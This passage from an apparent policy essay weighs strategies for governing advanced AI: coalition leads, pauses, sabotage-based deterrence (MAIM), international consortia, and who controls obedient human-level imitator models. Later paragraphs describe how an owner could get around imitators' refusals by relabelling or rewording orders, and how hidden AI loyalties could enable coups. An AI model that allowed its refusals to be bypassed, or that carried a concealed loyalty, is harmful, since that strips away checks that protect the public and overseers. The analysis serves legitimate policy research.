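Amodei described a version for countries, an "entente" strategy, in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and deny key resources to its adversaries. It would then use its advantage to become militarily stronger than its rivals and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that joined. He hoped the remaining adversaries would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

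A coalition could support a pause if it stopped at human-level imitators once it was far enough ahead. But the quickest way to build that lead is to use the RL that the pause would forbid. A coalition that renounced RL from the start would need a very large advantage in chips to stay ahead of a rival that didn't. The coalition would also have to stop voluntarily when continuing looked most rewarding. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally before it faced that choice.

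*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, has two endings. In the better one, the leading American developer slows down at the last minute to solve its safety problems. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, called that ending a "terrifying path" that nobody should aim for in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. A plan that relies on a last-minute pause has to allow for the developer noticing the danger too late, having too small a lead or failing to find a solution before the lead runs out, none of which happens in that ending.

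In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the search for an actor careful enough to build AGI and superintelligence first. He wants to stop everyone from building either and to build other kinds of AI instead. This avoids the problem of trusting the leader, but it depends on the broad restraint that the cautious actor was supposed to replace.

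### How rivals might respond

One of Dai's objections was that trying to control everyone else's AI could start a war that the cautious actor "can't necessarily win". *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) bases a theory of deterrence on a similar danger. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

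"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's project to build a system that could dominate it or escape everyone's control. It would start with spying and covert interference, then move on to open attacks if those failed. Since each power knows the others would do this, none can expect to reach superintelligence alone. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and in its view this already describes the situation between the great powers.

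If they are right, sabotage threatens the cautious actor as much as the reckless one. A rival can't observe a cautious leader's intentions. It sees only a lot of chips, tight security and a growing lead, and it would see the same things if the leader wanted to rule the world. If the leader has announced that it means to prevent anyone else from building advanced AI, the rival already knows that the leader intends to hold it back.

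A simple calculation shows when an attack would look worthwhile. Let *q* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will succeed in dominating it or cause a catastrophe, and let *K* be the harm if that happens. Sabotage prevents the harm with probability *s*, but leads to war with probability *w*, at a cost of *W*. The rival expects to gain from an attack if

*s* × *q* × *K* > *w* × *W*.

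Suppose war would be three times as bad as the harm from the project, and sabotage works 60% of the time (*s* = 60%). A rival that puts *q* at 50% would attack if it thought the risk of war was below 10%. At *q* = 10%, it would attack only if the risk was below 2%. So the threat is weak while a project is young and its purpose unclear. By the time the rival is convinced, the project may have spread to more sites or produced weights that spies and saboteurs can no longer contain, so *s* may be lower.

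Several critics focus on this uncertainty. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the research organization RAND, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can recognize, whereas a saboteur has to strike first, against a program whose progress it can only estimate. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) argues that intelligence agencies could miss a real breakthrough or see one that wasn't there. Missing a breakthrough would defeat the deterrent, and a false alarm could start an unnecessary conflict.

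In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accepts much of the logic but thinks the threat would come too late. *Superintelligence Strategy* is especially concerned with AI that improves itself with little human help, and by then there may not be time to respond. He would set the limit earlier, at something outsiders can recognize.

Human-level imitators could in principle be that earlier limit. A government might warn that it would tolerate imitators but act against anything stronger. But it often couldn't tell the two apart from outside. A nervous rival might attack a data center that was only running permitted systems, and people who relied on those imitators would lose them.

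Attacks on nuclear programs have had mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the attack turned Iraq's drift towards a nuclear weapons program into a determined, secret effort. But after Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria never rebuilt it. AI developers can copy their work to other sites, so the Iraqi case is probably the better guide to the effects of attacking an AI program, at least in a country with plenty of chips and money.

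Deterrence by sabotage still seems more useful as a reason to negotiate than as a replacement for an agreement. A leader that fears attack has a reason to let in inspectors, who can lower a rival's estimate of *q*. The rival has a reason to accept inspections because they are much safer than a strike. A leader that plans to stop everyone by itself can't honestly offer this reassurance.

### A single joint project

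Rivals would have less reason to attack a project they helped run. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making one secure international institution the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from doing so and share the benefits. If development paused at human-level imitators, people everywhere could use them while only the consortium studied how to build a successor.

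If one cautious consortium held back everyone else, it would have no close rival to race and could work slowly without losing its lead. Safety researchers could also study stronger systems there under supervision, which a complete ban wouldn't allow.

Supporters often compare such a project with CERN, the European physics laboratory that twelve governments founded in 1954. CERN has been very successful at sharing expensive machines, but its members never tried to stop other countries from doing particle physics. A joint AI project that leaves competitors free to continue would be one more team in the race, and in the race model, adding a team usually makes things worse.

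The fusion project ITER, which includes the US, China and Russia, shows that rivals can build something difficult together. Its members signed the agreement in 2006 and planned to produce the first plasma in 2016, but they now expect to begin research operations in 2034. Such a delay is a serious failure for a normal project, but during a pause on stronger AI it could be acceptable or even welcome, provided that nobody outside the project was moving faster.

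A joint project that includes only allies has a different effect. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine whether the US should merge its leading companies' AI efforts. A merger would end the race between those companies and might make it easier to slow down. But it could also alarm China into racing harder, and they are unsure which effect would be larger. They tentatively oppose the merger, mainly because it would put so much power in one place.

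The project would also be an attractive target for spies. Katzke and Futerman's argument about secrecy applies here too, since any member government could copy the results and withdraw. In a consortium that included both the US and China, each would need to believe that the other wouldn't do this, so the consortium would depend on most of the same inspections as a treaty.

### Who would control the one in charge

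Dai's last objection was that keeping control over billions of imitators, and through them over everyone else, might corrupt the values of whoever did it. He also doubted that anyone had found a robust way to maintain such control. More recently, Dai has written that he supports a pause partly because he thinks AGI increases the risk of totalitarianism, which his parents lived under.

Cohen was mainly answering a narrower question, whether the imitators might rebel. He thought their owner could easily control them, because the owner would decide what they saw, could reward or punish them with little effort, and would have a complete record of everything they did. He called this "a dictator's dream" and offered it as a reason for optimism. He also acknowledged that the arrangement could itself be nearly catastrophic if the imitators were conscious and experienced it as imprisonment, though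 he hoped that careful choice of training data could prevent this.

The imitators' owner is dangerous because the imitators are easy to control. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and police to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check. A small group could seize power by giving AI systems an overriding loyalty to its leader, by hiding such a loyalty inside systems that other people trust, or by keeping the most capable systems for itself.

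The owner of a faithful imitator could get around its refusals, even though a copy of a conscientious official would refuse an illegal order about as often as the official would. In Cohen's design, each group of people in the training data has a label, and the operator uses the label to choose which group to imitate. The owner could switch to copies of someone more obedient, or keep rewording the order until the same copies agreed, without anyone else having to know about the refusals.

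A government that led the effort would have extra advantages. It already controls an army, and it could describe surveillance of its opponents as a search for secret AI projects. That claim would be hard to disprove because enforcing a worldwide pause requires such broad powers.

Outsiders could make a seizure of power harder by insisting on conditions before they accept a leader. Independent inspectors could examine the imitators for hidden loyalties and keep logs that the owner can't alter. Courts and legislatures could have access to equally good imitators, so that they wouldn't depend on the executive's word. Several governments could each hold part of the authority needed to run many copies. But each condition also slows the leader down, and a coalition whose members can veto each other may struggle to act within a window of a few months.
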